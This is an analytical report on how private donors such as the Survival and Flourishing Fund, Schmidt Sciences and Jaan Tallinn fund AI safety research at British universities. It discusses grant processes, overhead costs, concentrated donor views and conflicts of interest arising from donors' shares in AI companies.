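The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes mostly Tallinn's money. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the fund's 2025 round totalled $34.33 million, 86 per cent of which went to AI safety. It has given British university centres only modest sums. By mid-2022 it had given FHI nearly $250,000 and CSER just over $200,000, according to the EA Forum.

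The fund has an unusual selection process in which several advisers each estimate how much good the next dollar would do at every applicant. They then use a program to take turns assigning small amounts to whichever applicant they rate highest, and Tallinn and any other donors make the final decision. If three advisers score one proposal 9, 1 and 1 and another 4, 4 and 4, the second has the higher average and would win under the distributed review in UKRI's explainable AI pilot. Under the fund's process, the first adviser can assign money to the first proposal without the others' support. This helps strange ideas, but also ideas that have impressed one person for bad reasons.

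Schmidt Sciences, financed by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, announced $10 million for 27 safety projects in early 2025, an average of about $370,000 per project. It also backs the Alignment Project.

All three funders are American, which affects how much a grant costs a university. The government's Charity Research Support Fund counts only income from charities based in the UK. American foundations also commonly limit overheads to about 10 per cent of direct costs. In the earlier example of a project with a full economic cost of £1 million and direct costs of £600,000, such a foundation would pay £660,000. The university would have to find the remaining £340,000 with no government support.

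Few British charities specialise in this field. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems behave towards one another and towards people, is registered in England but began with a $15 million commitment from a Swiss organisation. A university should therefore check both where a funder is registered, which affects the subsidy, and where its money comes from, which affects how long the funding is likely to last.

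### What these donors did that councils did not

Donors were paying for technical AI safety research at Oxford by 2011. EPSRC had no programme on verifying machines that learn until 2020, and the first large public fund for alignment research opened in 2025. The EU and the European Research Council had funded FHI earlier, but for research on human enhancement and on decisions under uncertainty.

The early money also helped to train researchers. Jan Leike spent time at FHI before helping to develop learning from human preferences at DeepMind. Evans and two of FHI's young researchers helped to create a test that AI developers still use to check whether language models repeat common falsehoods. These researchers might have found other posts, and FHI could not have known in 2015 which of them would matter. But the grants in the table total only about £22 million over 13 years, less than the government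 later spent on the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme alone, and technical safety was only one of FHI's subjects.

Speed is a clearer advantage, at least at the start. A reply in two weeks is much faster than UKRI's median of 195 days for a full decision, though it only tells an applicant whether to write a proposal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main rounds take several months. The university then has to accept the money, and FHI's experience suggests that delays at this stage can easily cancel out a week saved by the funder. An applicant can reduce the delay by asking the research office about the donor's terms before applying.

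### Few donors, with similar views

Tallinn gave about $51 million in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki, which ranks him second only to Coefficient Giving among donors in the field. If his fortune is about $900 million, as the same site estimates, he could keep giving at that rate for more than 17 years even if his investments earned nothing. A British researcher whom both donors reject has few funders of similar size left to approach. If either donor stopped funding the field, no other could quickly replace the money.

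The donors and the researchers they fund also tend to have learned about the subject from the same people. Tallinn became worried about AI in 2009 after reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk who had spoken at FHI's conference the year before. FHI later shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and Open Philanthropy drew on that movement's ideas. A donor who shares a researcher's assumptions will not ask for evidence of them, and researchers who dispute them may not bother to apply.

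But Open Philanthropy's money also helped pay for some of the most careful criticism of those assumptions. At the Global Priorities Institute, the philosopher David Thorstad wrote papers against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself beyond human control and against mathematical arguments that advanced AI will seek power. Academic posts probably made this easier, because university researchers do not have to please a donor every year. Research councils have shared assumptions too. A panel of engineers who all think human-level AI is a distraction would be no more varied than one whose members all fear it. The practical answer is to have both kinds of funder, so it matters that councils also pay for alignment research.

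### Fortunes that rise with AI

Some of these donors have money in the companies whose products the research is about. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic. Musk helped found OpenAI in the year he paid for the safety grants, and later started his own AI company. Tallinn says he invests to argue for safety from the inside. Even so, a researcher who found that a leading model was too dangerous to sell would reduce the wealth that pays for research like theirs.

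This problem is likely to grow. Longterm Wiki estimates that people connected with Anthropic could eventually have $27 billion to $76 billion for causes that effective altruists favour. The estimate rests on a February 2026 valuation and on guesses about what people will do with their shares, but even the lower figure is more than twice UKRI's yearly budget. A small fraction of it would exceed all British public spending on alignment to date.

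Donors can reasonably argue for holding shares in AI companies because the shares will rise if AI advances quickly, giving donors more to spend when safety research is most urgent. If progress stalls, donors will have less to spend, but the research will also be less urgent. However, donors who want researchers during a boom have to pay for their training years before it. Holding the shares also leaves donors with a conflict of interest.

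Donors who made their money in new industries can also lose it suddenly. In the summer of 2022, FHI staff were among the many people who travelled to the Bahamas to meet Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who planned to give large sums to reduce extreme risks. His business collapsed that autumn and turned out to be a fraud. Anyone who had hired staff because he had promised funding had to find the money for their salaries elsewhere.

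Public funders also change course. ARIA cancelled a competition, and the Alignment Project has not held its second round. But a ministry has to answer questions in Parliament about such changes, while a donor can stop without explaining. Donors could reduce the damage by promising a final year of support whenever they decide not to renew a grant. For one postdoctoral researcher, that would cost about £120,000 with overheads and give the university time to find another funder before the contract ran out.
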